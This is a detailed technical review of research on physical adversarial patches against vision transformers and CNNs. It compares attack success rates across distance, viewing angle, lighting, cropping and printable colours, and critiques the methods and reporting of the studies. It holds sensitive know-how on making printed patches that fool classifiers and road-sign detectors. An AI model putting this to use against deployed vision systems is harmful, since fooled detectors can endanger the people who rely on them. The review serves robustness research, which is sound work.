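Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as CNNs and more robust than ordinary vision transformers. In Shao's tests, Swin was easier to attack than ViT, and a 48-pixel patch succeeded about nine times as often on Swin-B as on ViT-B/16. Both results could be correct, because the patches and the models' training differed.

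Gu and colleagues attacked one tile-sized area. They suggest that Swin resists such an attack because it computes attention within local windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer, so a small patch cannot draw attention from the whole image and is grouped with different neighbours as the windows shift. A larger patch should weaken this protection. In standard Swin, the windows in the first layers are 28 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel patch covers at most a third of a window, whereas a 48-pixel patch can cover all of it. Standard Swin also starts with tiles only 4 pixels wide, so a patch at a random position lines up with them once in 16 times, compared with once in 256 for ViT-B/16. Both the window size and the tile size would help a large patch at a random position, but neither study isolated their effects.

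Training may matter as much. Gu and colleagues trained their models under matched settings, while Shao used ready-made weights. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues measured how much training alone can change the result. Under an attack with optimised textured patches, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and the transformer DeiT-small kept 47.7%. The same ResNet-50 kept 52.4% when trained with two methods of varying the training pictures. Most of the gain came from CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another and so accustoms the model to foreign patches. Shao attributes Swin's weakness to its emphasis on low-level features, but a comparison of downloaded models cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

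Later results do not settle whether Swin or ViT-B/16 is easier to fool. With randomly placed 64-pixel patches, Kazoom and colleagues obtained the target label in 11.53% of cases on Swin-B and 57.91% on ViT-B/16. With 32-pixel patches, Swin-B was the more vulnerable model, with a rate of 6.35% compared with 0.53% for ViT-B/16. *Securing Tiny Transformer-based Computer Vision Models* compares a small Swin with a small CNN, ConvNeXt, at detecting people. Optimised patches reduced average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false alarms, to 12.8% for Swin and 15.2% for ConvNeXt. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that Swin resembles CNNs, although here both were easy to fool. A ranking of Swin and ViT-B/16 probably holds only for a particular kind of patch and set of weights.

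### Whether the attack needs a generator

Shao presents the generator as the way to avoid the alignment problem. The abstract of *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*, a 2024 paper on G-Patch, goes further and reports that optimising the pixels directly does not give a reliable attack at random locations. Under simulated physical noise, G-Patch had a targeted ASR above 90%, while other methods stayed below 10%. The abstract does not name those methods or describe how the researchers tuned them, so the gap could be due to weak comparison methods.

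Direct optimisation adjusts the 19,200 numbers that make up an 80-pixel colour patch, so it could in principle reach any pattern a generator can produce. But the generator may make the search easier. When the patch moves at every step, each of its pixels falls on a different part of a tile, and the gradient updates may largely cancel out. A convolutional generator changes many pixels together and tends to repeat similar textures across the patch, so the model would receive much the same input wherever the grid falls. If this conjecture is right, a better-tuned direct search could close much of the gap.

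Chattopadhyay and colleagues provide some evidence that direct optimisation works on ViT-B/16. Before testing their defence, they attacked the undefended model with the type of patch Brown and colleagues introduced. Their formula adjusts the pixels directly and averages over images and over random changes of scale, rotation and position. The 40-pixel patch that reduced the model's accuracy to 3.6% was of this type, and patches 45 and 50 pixels wide reduced it to 2.9% and 1.2%. The 50-pixel patch covers 5% of the image, about as much as the G-Patch that succeeded only 6.7% of the time. The two results are compatible because any wrong label lowers accuracy, whereas Shao counted only the target label as a success. GDPA, an attack that uses a generator, looked weaker in the same tests, leaving 12.9% accuracy at 50 pixels. However, its figures are among those repeated under another attack, so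 they can't be used as evidence against generators.

Kazoom and colleagues report that targeted attacks with 64-pixel patches succeeded 11.31% of the time with Brown and colleagues' method, 77.51% with LaVAN and 94.57% with G-Patch. LaVAN, which Gu and colleagues used for their one-tile patches, optimises pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues' method does. If these rates are right, one direct method was weak and the other fairly strong. But the rates are hard to trust, because Kazoom and colleagues do not name the victim model for this comparison, and their rate for G-Patch is well above the 69.6% that Shao measured on ViT-B/16 at the same size. They also report that their own attack produced the target label more often (99.98%) than it produced any wrong label (99.83%), which is impossible.

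In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues also optimised the pixels directly, and they placed the patches at random positions during both optimisation and testing. The patches fooled four versions of ViT-B/16, with ASRs from 40.04% to 99.97%, which shows that a patch for ViT-B/16 can work at random positions without a generator. But these patches covered 30–60% of the image and only had to change "person" to "non-person", whereas Shao's largest patch covered 12.8% and had to produce one target label out of 1,000. A fair test of the generator would compare both methods using the same target label, patch size, random positions and computing time.

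### Four versions of ViT-B/16

Cools and colleagues fine-tuned each of four published sets of weights to tell people from other things. They cut 25,000 pictures of people and other objects out of COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. They froze the first eight of the model's twelve layers and retrained the last four, so each version kept much of what it had learned before.

They then optimised patches to lower the model's probability for "person", using EOT with a broad range of transformations. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, resized and sheared it, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise. They also added creases like those a patch might have on clothing. Two penalties kept the pattern smooth and close to a natural picture.

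| Starting weights | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k | 99.40% | 59.60% | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 | 94.20% | 32.80% | 65.17% |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k | 99.40% | 33.40% | 66.40% |
| DINO | 95.80% | 0.02% | 99.97% |

ImageNet-21k is a larger set of labelled images than ImageNet-1k, and DINO and DINOv3 are methods of training without labels. Cools and colleagues define the ASR as the share of images of people that the model misses. The published figures instead match the relative fall in accuracy, though the difference is small here. For example, the relative fall for the third model is (99.40 − 33.40)/99.40 = 66.40%.

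The paper gives two accounts of how Cools and colleagues made the patches. According to its introduction, they made them on YOLOv5, a CNN detector, and transferred them to the transformers. The description of the method suggests that they optimised the patches on the transformers themselves. It lists a separate number of optimisation steps for each target model, the loss uses the classifier's own probability for "person", and the discussion of the results mentions a patch "generated for the vitb-in21k model". The second account is more likely. In that case, only the technique for making patches carried over from CNNs, and the ASRs do not support the paper's conclusion that the patches themselves transfer from CNNs to transformers.

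The pictures are close crops of single objects, so a patch that fills 30–60% of a picture will often hide much of the person, and this alone may cause some of the errors. Cools and colleagues did not test patches of the same size showing random noise or an ordinary picture, and they leave that comparison to future work. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 40.04% or 66.40% is due to the optimised pattern.

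The result for DINOv3 is the least certain. The table above lists its accuracy without a patch as 94.20%, but the paper's table of fine-tuning results lists 81.00%, with only 68.58% of people recognised. If the fine-tuning figures are right, the model misses about 31% of people even when no patch is in view, and the attack gain would be about 36 percentage points instead of 61.

Even so, covering the person cannot easily explain a gap as wide as that between 40.04% and 99.97%, because it affects all four versions in much the same way. The length of the optimisation cannot easily explain it either, because the most and least robust versions had almost the same number of steps (3,039 for DINO and 3,024 for the ImageNet-21k version). However, each result comes from a single random seed, and another run might have found a better patch for the more robust versions.

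Cools and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ViT versions to the size of the pre-training dataset. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the public model card, the version they list under ImageNet-1k was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The extra fine-tuning may have made this version easier to fool, or the attack may have found a better patch, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

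The name "ViT-B/16" therefore does not identify a model precisely enough to predict how well a patch will work. The ImageNet experiments may also have used different weights from one another. Without a patch, ViT-B/16 labelled 85.0% of images correctly in Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, 80.5% in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' and about 78% in Kazoom and colleagues'. Differences in the test images or their preparation could account for part of this spread, but an ASR from one of these studies may still not hold for the model in another.

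An attacker who does not know which version is in use has to rely on transfer, and there is little evidence on how well that works. Shao describes patch transfer between different models as ineffective, while the 2024 abstract reports that G-Patch does transfer. Noselidze found that patches transferred better within a family of models than between families, and that patches optimised on a mixture of transformers and CNNs did best across families. Cools and colleagues show one example of transfer between versions of ViT-B/16. When they pasted a patch made for the ImageNet-21k version into a picture of a person, the other version's probability for "person" fell from 99.35% to 30.28%. They do not report a success rate over many images.

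## Calculated and simulated effects of distance, angle, light and printing

An 80-pixel G-Patch fools ViT-B/16 almost every time in image files, but the width of a printed patch in pixels depends on the size of the print, the position of the camera and how the software prepares the photograph. Unless the software crops tightly, a patch on A4 paper is 80 pixels wide only when the phone is well under a metre away. The effects of light and ink are harder to calculate, so researchers have simulated them.

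### Projected size and distance

The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point through which light travels in straight lines. It ignores blur and lens distortion, but it is accurate enough to estimate how large a flat patch facing the camera will appear:

w = f·W/d

Here w is the projected size in pixels, W is the real width of the patch, d is its distance from the camera and f is the focal length in pixels. For an image N pixels wide with a field of view φ, f = (N/2)/tan(φ/2).

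According to Google, the main camera of the Pixel 6a, the phone Shao used, has a focal length equivalent to 27 mm on a film camera. This gives a horizontal field of view of about 65°. If the software shrinks the full width of the photograph to 224 pixels, the focal length is 112/tan(32.5°), or about 176 pixels. A patch 20 cm wide, close to the largest square that fits on A4 paper, then spans 176 × 0.20/0.44 = 80 pixels at a distance of 0.44 m. It spans 64 pixels at 0.55 m, 48 pixels at 0.73 m and about 18 pixels at 2 m. A patch would need to be 91 cm wide to span 80 pixels at 2 m.

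At 18 pixels wide, the patch is barely wider than a tile, so it covers a complete tile at only 9 of the 256 possible offsets from the grid. The photographer has little control over the offset, because at a distance of 0.44 m a sideways movement of 2.5 mm shifts the patch by one pixel.

Shao's digital ASRs of 97.1% at 80 pixels, 69.6% at 64 and 6.7% at 48 come from separate patches, each optimised at its own size, so they don't show how one printed patch would perform as the camera moves back. Moving back 29 cm, to 0.73 m, would shrink the image of a printed 80-pixel patch to 48 pixels, leaving less fine detail and a texture at the wrong scale for the tiles. It would probably do worse than a patch designed for 48 pixels. An attacker could instead use EOT to optimise one patch over a range of sizes, which might help at a distance but weaken the patch close up.

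The simulation in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* is closer to the real situation because it keeps the same patch and moves the camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera placed a 2 m patch on vehicles in aerial pictures rendered from almost directly above. They attacked SegFormer-B0, a small transformer that labels every pixel, and counted only vehicles that the model located without the patch. An attack succeeded if, with the patch, the region the model marked as the vehicle no longer matched the true region well enough. The widths in the table are based on the virtual camera's focal length of 711 pixels.

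| Altitude | Width of the patch in the picture | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 3.6% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of at most three vehicles, and SegFormer-B0 performs a different task, so the thresholds do not apply to ViT-B/16. Still, the steep fall is better evidence of how distance affects a finished patch than Shao's comparison of patch sizes.

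Distance also removes detail. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many of the pattern's own pixels fall within one pixel of the photograph, measured along one side:

ρ = R·g/s

R is the number of pixels across the pattern, s is its real width and g is the real distance that one image pixel spans. For their patch, with R = 256, s = 2 m and g = 0.056 m, ρ is about 7.2. They blurred the pattern to match during optimisation, so that the attack could not depend on detail the camera would lose. For an 80-pixel G-Patch printed 20 cm wide, ρ is 1 at 0.44 m and about 4.5 at 2 m. At 2 m, each image pixel averages about 20 pattern pixels.

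Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches less sensitive to this averaging by building them from larger areas of flat colour. During optimisation, they grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour into single-colour regions and adjusted the regions' borders and colours together. In a digital test, their best patch reduced the average precision of a person detector from 100% to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for a standard patch and 92.2% for random noise. Grouping the pixels of a finished patch brought no such benefit. The advantage almost disappeared on DETR, a transformer detector for which they had not optimised the patches. Average precision there was 50.6% with their patch and 51.2% with the standard one. The test did not vary patch size separately, so the gain may not come entirely from better resistance to shrinking.

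### Resizing and cropping

Not all published versions of ViT-B/16 prepare photographs in the same way. The *vit-base-patch16-224* version on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is set to resize photographs to 224 by 224 pixels without cropping. This squeezes an ordinary 4:3 photograph into a square, so a square patch that is 80 pixels wide after resizing is about 107 pixels high. Shao optimised only square patches, and the published tests do not show how well they withstand this distortion.

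With the settings for another version on Hugging Face, the software shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is about 249 pixels, then keeps only the central 224-pixel square. The proportions stay correct, and the focal length rises to about 260 pixels. The table compares these settings with a tighter crop, a square half as wide as the photograph. All distances are for a 20 cm patch.

| Preparation | Focal length | Distance for 80 pixels | Distance for 48 pixels | Width at 2 m |
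|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph resized | 176 pixels | 0.44 m | 0.73 m | 18 pixels |
| Central crop | 260 pixels | 0.65 m | 1.08 m | 26 pixels |
| Crop to half the width | 352 pixels | 0.88 m | 1.47 m | 35 pixels |

The same print can therefore be just as large in the model's input at twice the distance, so a reported distance is hard to interpret unless the crop is also reported.

Some systems first locate an object and then crop the photograph around it. If the crop shows a region of real width R at the patch's distance, a patch of real width W is 224·W/R pixels wide in the model's input, regardless of distance. A 20 cm patch beside a cup, in a crop that shows 40 cm of the table, is 112 pixels wide whether the camera is one metre away or five. Distance then matters mainly because the photograph captures less detail from farther away. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the patch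 spans about 314 pixels at 2 m, which is more than the model needs, but only about 63 at 10 m, and enlarging it to 112 doesn't recover the lost detail. The crop must also be wide enough to include the patch. In rendered scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that zooming in raised an attack's success until the effect levelled off or the picture lost too much of its surroundings.

### Turning the patch away from the camera

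When a patch of width w turns by an angle θ about its vertical axis, foreshortening reduces its projected width to roughly w·cos θ, while its height stays about the same. A turn of 45° narrows an 80-pixel patch to about 57 pixels, and a turn of 60° narrows it to 40. At 45°, the patch usually covers 8 or 12 complete tiles, compared with 16 when it faces the camera.

The square also becomes a trapezium, because one edge is now closer to the camera than the other. When the image is centrally cropped and the centre of the patch is 0.65 m from the camera, the nearer edge is about 90 pixels high and the farther one about 72, so the texture is coarser near the closer edge. G-Patch's training images contained no trapezium-shaped patches, because Shao always pasted the patch upright and flat.

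In the aerial simulation, the ASR on SegFormer-B0 fell from 28.9% within 10° of vertical to 7.4% at 30–40°, 4.0% at 40–50° and zero beyond 60°. Foreshortening explains only part of this decline. At a fixed altitude, a camera looking down at 45° is 1.41 times as far from the vehicle as one directly overhead. The extra distance halves the patch's area in the image, and foreshortening reduces it further, to about 35% of its area when viewed from overhead. The researchers also optimised the patch only on views within 8° of vertical, so including slanted views in EOT might have slowed the decline.

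### Brightness, colour and noise in G-Patch's tests

Shao ran three digital tests intended to represent lighting and printing, all with 80-pixel patches. To test brightness, Shao lowered k, which caps the generator's pixel values at 2k. When the range was cut from 0–1 to 0–0.5, the patch kept more than 80% of its ASR on ViT-B/16, and its ASR fell less on Swin-B. If the ViT-B/16 ASR started at the 97.1% reported earlier, it stayed above roughly 78%.

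Shao trained each configuration for 40 rounds, so the generator probably produced a new patch for each brightness range. If so, the result shows that an attacker can design an effective dark patch, but not how well a patch designed for the full range would work in poor light.

Even darkening a finished patch would not reproduce a dark room. Let a be a factor below 1. Darkening only the patch gives

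x′ = M·(a·p) + (1 − M)·x

whereas turning down a lamp that lights the whole scene gives, approximately,

x′ = a·[M·p + (1 − M)·x]

In the first image, the patch loses contrast while the object beside it stays bright. In the second, both darken together, and a phone can largely cancel the factor a with a longer exposure. The longer exposure adds blur from hand movement, and poor light makes sensor noise more prominent. The first formula better describes a shadow that falls on the patch but not the object.

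For the colour test, Shao added a constant to every pixel in some of the colour channels. These patches used only values from 0 to 0.8 to leave room for the addition. The ASR on ViT-B/16 was 91.6% with the original colours, and 90.9% and 90.7% after two different shifts. The ASR on Swin-B stayed between 98.9% and 99.7%. Shao concludes that the patch does not rely on colour to deceive the model.

That conclusion is too broad to rest on two shifts that left the texture unchanged. ViT-B/16 multiplies each tile's pixels by a fixed matrix, so adding a constant to a colour channel adds the same vector to the token of every tile inside the patch and leaves the differences between those tokens unchanged. Coloured light instead multiplies each channel by a factor, and a printer changes some colours much more than others. Both alter the contrasts within the pattern, which Shao's shifts preserved.

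For the noise test, Shao added random noise to patches with values from 0 to 0.6. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states the strength of the noise in decibels:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(signal power/noise power)

At 7 dB, the noise has 20% of the signal's power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the noise amplitude is √0.2, or about 45%, of the signal's. Shao's description of this level as a "20% random color drift" makes the disturbance sound much milder than it was.

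| SNR | Noise power | Noise amplitude | ASR listed for ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10% | 32% | 83.4% |
| 7 dB | 20% | 45% | 81.6% |
| 5.2 dB | 30% | 55% | 69.1% |
| 4 dB | 40% | 63% | 56.2% |

Shao's table lists the same four percentages for Swin-B, almost certainly through a copying error. The figures more likely belong to ViT-B/16, because Swin-B stayed close to 100% in the other tests, while the ViT-B/16 patches with a restricted range had already fallen to about 92% or below before any noise was added. Shao gives no noise-free ASR for the 0–0.6 patches, so the table cannot show how much of the loss at 10 dB is due to noise.

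Independent noise may also be an easy test, because each number in a token is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values, in which independent errors partly cancel. Blur and printing errors affect neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so they cancel less.

### Lighting and geometry fitted to real road signs

Shao changed the patch without regard to the picture around it. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) used the lighting and geometry in each picture to calculate how a patch would look on 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world.

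To model the geometry, the researchers traced the sign's outline and fitted a polygon or an ellipse to it. They then matched four reference points, such as the corners of a square sign, to the same points on a standard front view. These four pairs determine a perspective transform, which flattens and tilts the patch to match the sign in the photo. Triangular signs have only three such points, so they allow only a simpler transform. The researchers checked every result by eye and corrected the errors.

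For the lighting, they reduced each sign's appearance to two numbers and changed every pixel value P of the patch to

P′ = α·P + β

They set β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.45 on a sign in shade, β is 0.15 and α is 0.30. Black in the patch file then becomes 0.15, white becomes 0.45, and the pattern loses 70% of its contrast. Shao's darker patches, by comparison, could still use true black.

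To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a printed patch. They digitally added the patch to the photographs without one and compared the results with the photographs of the printed patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 levels out of 255. The perspective transform placed the patch's corners more accurately than moving and scaling alone (average error 1.13 versus 1.72). The check measured how similar the patches looked but did not test whether they fooled a model equally often.

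Hingun and colleagues then attacked three sign detectors. Faster R-CNN and YOLOF are built on a CNN, and DINO, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name mentioned earlier, is built on a small Swin transformer. A single patch had to work on all signs of the same shape and size. The attack succeeded if a detector missed or misclassified a sign that it had detected correctly without the patch. For comparison, they also ran a simpler test of a kind common in earlier work. They pasted a drawn sign at a random place, rotated it by up to 15° and did not match it to the light.

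| Detector | 25 cm square, simple test | 25 cm square, fitted to real signs | Two 25 × 51 cm rectangles, simple test | Two 25 × 51 cm rectangles, fitted to real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Realistic conditions cut the small patch's ASR by about half or more. The large patches still succeeded on more than four in five signs, but they cover much of a sign and would be conspicuous on a road. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than earlier tests implied, which is fair for small patches.

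The simple test did not predict which signs were vulnerable. The longer *REAP* preprint (2022) reports that, with Faster R-CNN, the small patch had an ASR of 97.5% on drawn octagonal signs and 100% on drawn square ones, but 27.7% and 80.1% on real signs. Because the drop was much larger for octagonal signs, no single correction factor could convert the rates for drawn signs into those for real ones.

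Much of the difference came from the lighting. When the researchers kept the perspective transform but left the patch at its original brightness, the ASR rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, a little under half the gap between the two tests. Replacing the perspective transform with simple moving and scaling had much less effect. The researchers describe lighting as more important than geometry, but the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of distance, because even the simpler transform shrank the patch to suit the size of the sign.

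The aerial simulation, which varied distance directly, suggests instead that lighting has little effect. The ASR on SegFormer-B0 ranged only from 10.8% to 17.4% across morning, midday and evening light, far less than it varied with altitude. The two results are compatible because REAP compares realistic lighting with none, whereas the aerial pictures differ only in time of day and all show clear weather.

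The attacker gained little by preparing for changes in light. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes or noise while optimising the small patch, as in EOT. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the original patch and between 15.4% and 16.1% with the new ones. Lost contrast may be a harder problem than variation in lighting, since the optimiser can't restore contrast that the scene has removed.

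### Colours a printer can reproduce

REAP's lighting formula starts from the patch file, so it assumes that the printer reproduced the file's colours. Shrestha and colleagues tested one printer by printing a chart of 216 colours spread evenly over the range available in an image file, scanning it and comparing each printed colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the ΔE scale, which measures how different two colours look and on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible. One colour in twenty differed by 24.9 or more.

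The printer's main weakness was in reproducing vivid colours. Average chroma, a measure of how far a colour is from grey, fell from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 on paper, so a patch with saturated reds, greens and blues would print much duller.

To find out how much this hinders an attacker, the researchers optimised two kinds of patch that differed only in the colours allowed. One kind could use the evenly spread colours, including many that the printer could not produce, while the other was limited to colours they had measured on paper. They made three patches of each kind with different random seeds and tested them in the rendered aerial pictures. They optimised every patch on SegFormer-B0 and a CNN detector, so its success on the other models depends on transfer. The table shows the average ASR, with the rate for an ordinary printed design of the same size as a control.

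| Model | Type | Evenly spread colours | Printable colours | Ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | CNN | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| FCN-R50 | CNN | 18.7% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Transformer | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Transformer | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Transformer | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
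| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" | Transformer | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |

Limiting patches to printable colours made the attack stronger on DeepLabv3 and both SegFormers, and weaker on CLIPSeg, which finds objects from a written description. For the other three models, results with and without this limit overlapped across seeds. The four detectors in the study, all CNNs, were hard to fool with either kind of patch. In the first run, no patch beat the ordinary design by more than 2.6 percentage points on any of them.

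The researchers suspected that the duller palette had pushed the optimiser towards simpler patterns that survive photography. Eleven further patches for SegFormer-B0 did not support this. Making an eight-colour palette almost as vivid as the evenly spread colours hardly changed the ASR, and using more colours had no consistent effect. The choice of hues mattered much more. Three palettes with the same number of colours and the same intended lightness and chroma, but different random hues, gave ASRs of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Each of these palettes had only one run, but repeated runs with one palette typically differed by about 2 percentage points, so chance variation in the optimisation is unlikely to explain the whole range.

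Shao's claim that colour hardly matters therefore looks less general. Shao shifted the colours of finished patches, whereas Shrestha and colleagues optimised a new patch for each palette. A finished patch may still work after a uniform colour shift, even though some sets of hues allow a stronger patch than others.

The experiment also leaves out the most damaging case, because the patches with evenly spread colours kept those colours in the simulation, including the ones that the printer could not produce. The result therefore indicates that an attacker who plans for the printer need not lose much effectiveness, but not that an attacker can ignore the printer. G-Patch's generator is not restricted to printable colours.

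Making a patch fully realistic did clearly reduce its effectiveness. Besides limiting the colours, Shrestha and colleagues could require smooth areas, remove fine detail and keep the patch similar to an ordinary cargo marking. With all these restrictions applied, the ASR of a 2 m patch seen from almost directly above fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the restricted patch was optimised for twice as many steps. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the size of the restrictions' effect is uncertain. Such restrictions also do not guarantee that a simulation will predict the printed result. Woo and Lee penalised unprintable colours and abrupt changes in their aerial patches, yet printing still changed which placement worked best.

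### Transformers and CNNs under the same simulated conditions

In the table above, transformers mostly look harder to fool by transfer than CNNs, even though the patches came partly from a transformer. The highest figure, 77.5% for DeepLabv3, is misleading because the model located only 27% of the vehicles when they had no patch, so the figure covers a small and possibly unusual group.

UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T and UPerNet-Swin-T allow a closer comparison because they differ only in the network that extracts the features, which is a CNN in the first and a transformer in the second. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also optimised a patch directly on each model. At first, the transformer seemed almost immune, as its patch beat the ordinary design by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the CNN's patch.

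The problem was in the attack's loss, which used the probability that a pixel belongs to a vehicle. The Swin model was so confident about a typical vehicle pixel that the gradient with respect to its raw score was only about 0.0003. Lovisotto and colleagues had found the same vanishing gradient in attention weights and fixed it in a similar way. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the probability with the raw score and changed how the optimiser chose among the inks. The patches then beat the ordinary design by 5.6 points on Swin and 15.2 on ConvNeXt.

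Swin remained more robust than ConvNeXt, but these are single runs, and the first result shows that a weak attack can easily make a model look robust. In the earlier person-detection comparison, a small Swin and a ConvNeXt were both easy to fool. None of these simulations tested ViT-B/16, whose attention spans the whole image instead of Swin's local windows, so Swin's advantage may not extend to ViT-B/16.

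## Printed patches photographed and shown to a vision transformer

Few researchers have printed a patch, photographed it and given the photographs to a vision transformer. Shao did so with ViT-B/16 in 2023 and concluded that a printed G-Patch works in any position and light. But Shao published only eight pictures and no success rate, which is not enough to establish that conclusion. In 2026, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects and photographed them from many positions. A vision transformer gave the attacker's label to 45.26% of the photographs. From less than a metre away, the patches succeeded in 62.57% of nearly head-on photographs, but in only 0.19% of those from an angle of 45° or more. These rates do not refute Shao's conclusion, because Yuan and Zhang tested a different kind of patch.

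### Eight photographs of printed G-Patches

Shao printed G-Patches on A4 paper with an HP laser printer, placed them beside objects and photographed them with a Google Pixel 6a. At least some of the patches had a restricted brightness range. Shao took the photographs indoors and outdoors, at various distances and angles and in different light. ViT-B/16 then classified them. Shao chose this model because it had been harder to fool than Swin-B in tests on image files. The paper shows eight of the photographs with the model's predictions, one row from outdoors and one from indoors. Some of the outdoor photographs were taken with a tilted camera or show the patch on bent paper.

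Shao does not report the total number of photographs or how many of them fooled the model. It is also unclear whether a success required the target label or any wrong label. The paper omits the distances, angles and light levels, the printed size of the patch, and how the software cropped each picture.

Without these details, "different distances" has little meaning. It could refer to 30 and 50 cm, or to half a metre and three metres. Cropping a photo to half its width also doubles the distance at which a print reaches a given projected size. "Outdoor lighting" is just as vague, because direct sun can be ten times as bright as open shade.

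*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a very small pilot test of a printed patch made for a bottle. Without the patch, the detector YOLOv5 found the bottle with more than 90% confidence. The table shows YOLOv5's top prediction with the patch in each of the four conditions.

| Object | Distance | Angle | Top prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
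| Original bottle | 40 cm | 0° | Chair | 0.59 |
| Original bottle | 50 cm | 10° | TV monitor | 0.35 |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm | 0° | Bottle | 0.41 |
| New bottle 2 | 54 cm | 0° | Bottle | 0.81 |

On the two new bottles, the detector kept the right label but drew the box in the wrong place. Four results are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the label changed only on the original bottle and that the test covered just 14 cm of distance and 10° of tilt. Readers cannot determine such limits from Shao's eight pictures.

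The later version of the G-Patch work is *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*, which ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists as a 2024 workshop paper by Shao alone. Its abstract mentions "a series of challenging physical-world experiments" but gives no figures for them. The abstract's ASR of over 90% comes from synthetic tests with simulated noise, although the title could suggest a physical result. Noselidze reports no printed test.

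### What the eight photographs can support

Suppose that the eight photographs were a random sample and that the patch succeeded in all of them. If its true success rate is p, the chance of eight successes in eight independent trials is p⁸. A patch that fails one time in five would still produce such a run about 17% of the time, since 0.8⁸ = 0.168. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which the chance falls to 2.5%:

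p = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63

Even with eight successes out of eight, the patch could therefore still fail more than a third of the time. With one failure, the lower end of the interval for its success rate would fall to about 47%.

However, Shao presents these pictures as only some of the results, not a random sample, and selection can make a weak patch look reliable. If a patch worked only 10% of the time, 100 pictures of it would have a 79% chance of including at least eight successes. Eight pictures could therefore support a lower bound of 63% under ideal conditions, but the published ones support no lower bound.

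Informal photography is a smaller problem than incomplete reporting. Kurakin and colleagues also took their photographs by hand, without careful control of light, angle or distance, but they explained how they chose the images and counted failures as well as successes. Their results therefore give a rate for the conditions they happened to have.

The eight pictures are better evidence that a printed patch can fool ViT-B/16 at all, because one genuine success is enough to show this. If the model gave the target label, coincidence is unlikely, because the attacker had picked that label from 1,000. A photograph of the same scene with an ordinary printed pattern would strengthen the evidence, but Shao describes no such comparison.

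The photographs are also relevant to whether the attack needs alignment, and selection matters much less for this question. Even an upright patch of the right size is aligned at only one offset in 256, so if the attack needed alignment, a photographer would have to take about 2,000 pictures on average to get eight successes. A tilted or bent patch could not align at all, because its edges would no longer form an upright square. If Shao is right that the predictions are successes, they are good evidence that a printed patch does not need alignment.

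### Seven objects with patches made for one view

Yuan and Zhang used three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday objects (a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope), each in its own scene. They first photographed every object without a patch from many sides, partly to build a 3D model of the scene. They then chose one camera view, the anchor view, and optimised a patch that made the classifier give the object a chosen wrong label in that view. They printed the patch, attached it to the object and took new photographs from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph, which let them sort the results by distance and angle.

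Yuan and Zhang optimised the patches on the same vision transformer that classified the photographs, so this was a white-box attack. They cite the original vision transformer paper for this model but do not say which version they used, and they name ViT-B/16 only for their later rendered tests. The physical test probably used ViT-B/16 too, but this is unconfirmed, so the 45.26% is reported here as a result for an unspecified vision transformer.

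For the main part of the objective, they used a margin loss that compares the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. Its standard form is

L = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

where zₜ is the target label's score, zᵢ are the scores of the other labels and κ is the lead that the attacker demands. Yuan and Zhang set κ to 0, so the loss stops falling as soon as the target label is ahead. If the target scores 9.1 and the runner-up 9.0, the optimiser gains nothing by widening the lead in that view. Shao's objective, by contrast, continues to reward a higher probability for the target. A narrow lead may disappear when the patch goes through a printer and a camera, so a larger κ might have produced stronger printed patches.

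The default settings also include penalties for unprintable colours, abrupt changes between pixels and large pixel changes. Yuan and Zhang used EOT to prepare the patch for other views, averaging the loss over eight altered pictures at every step. The table lists the main alterations.

| Alteration | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation within the picture | up to 20° either way |
| Scale | 0.7 to 1.25 |
| Shift | up to 12 pixels |
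| Brightness, contrast and colour | each multiplied by 0.75 to 1.25 |
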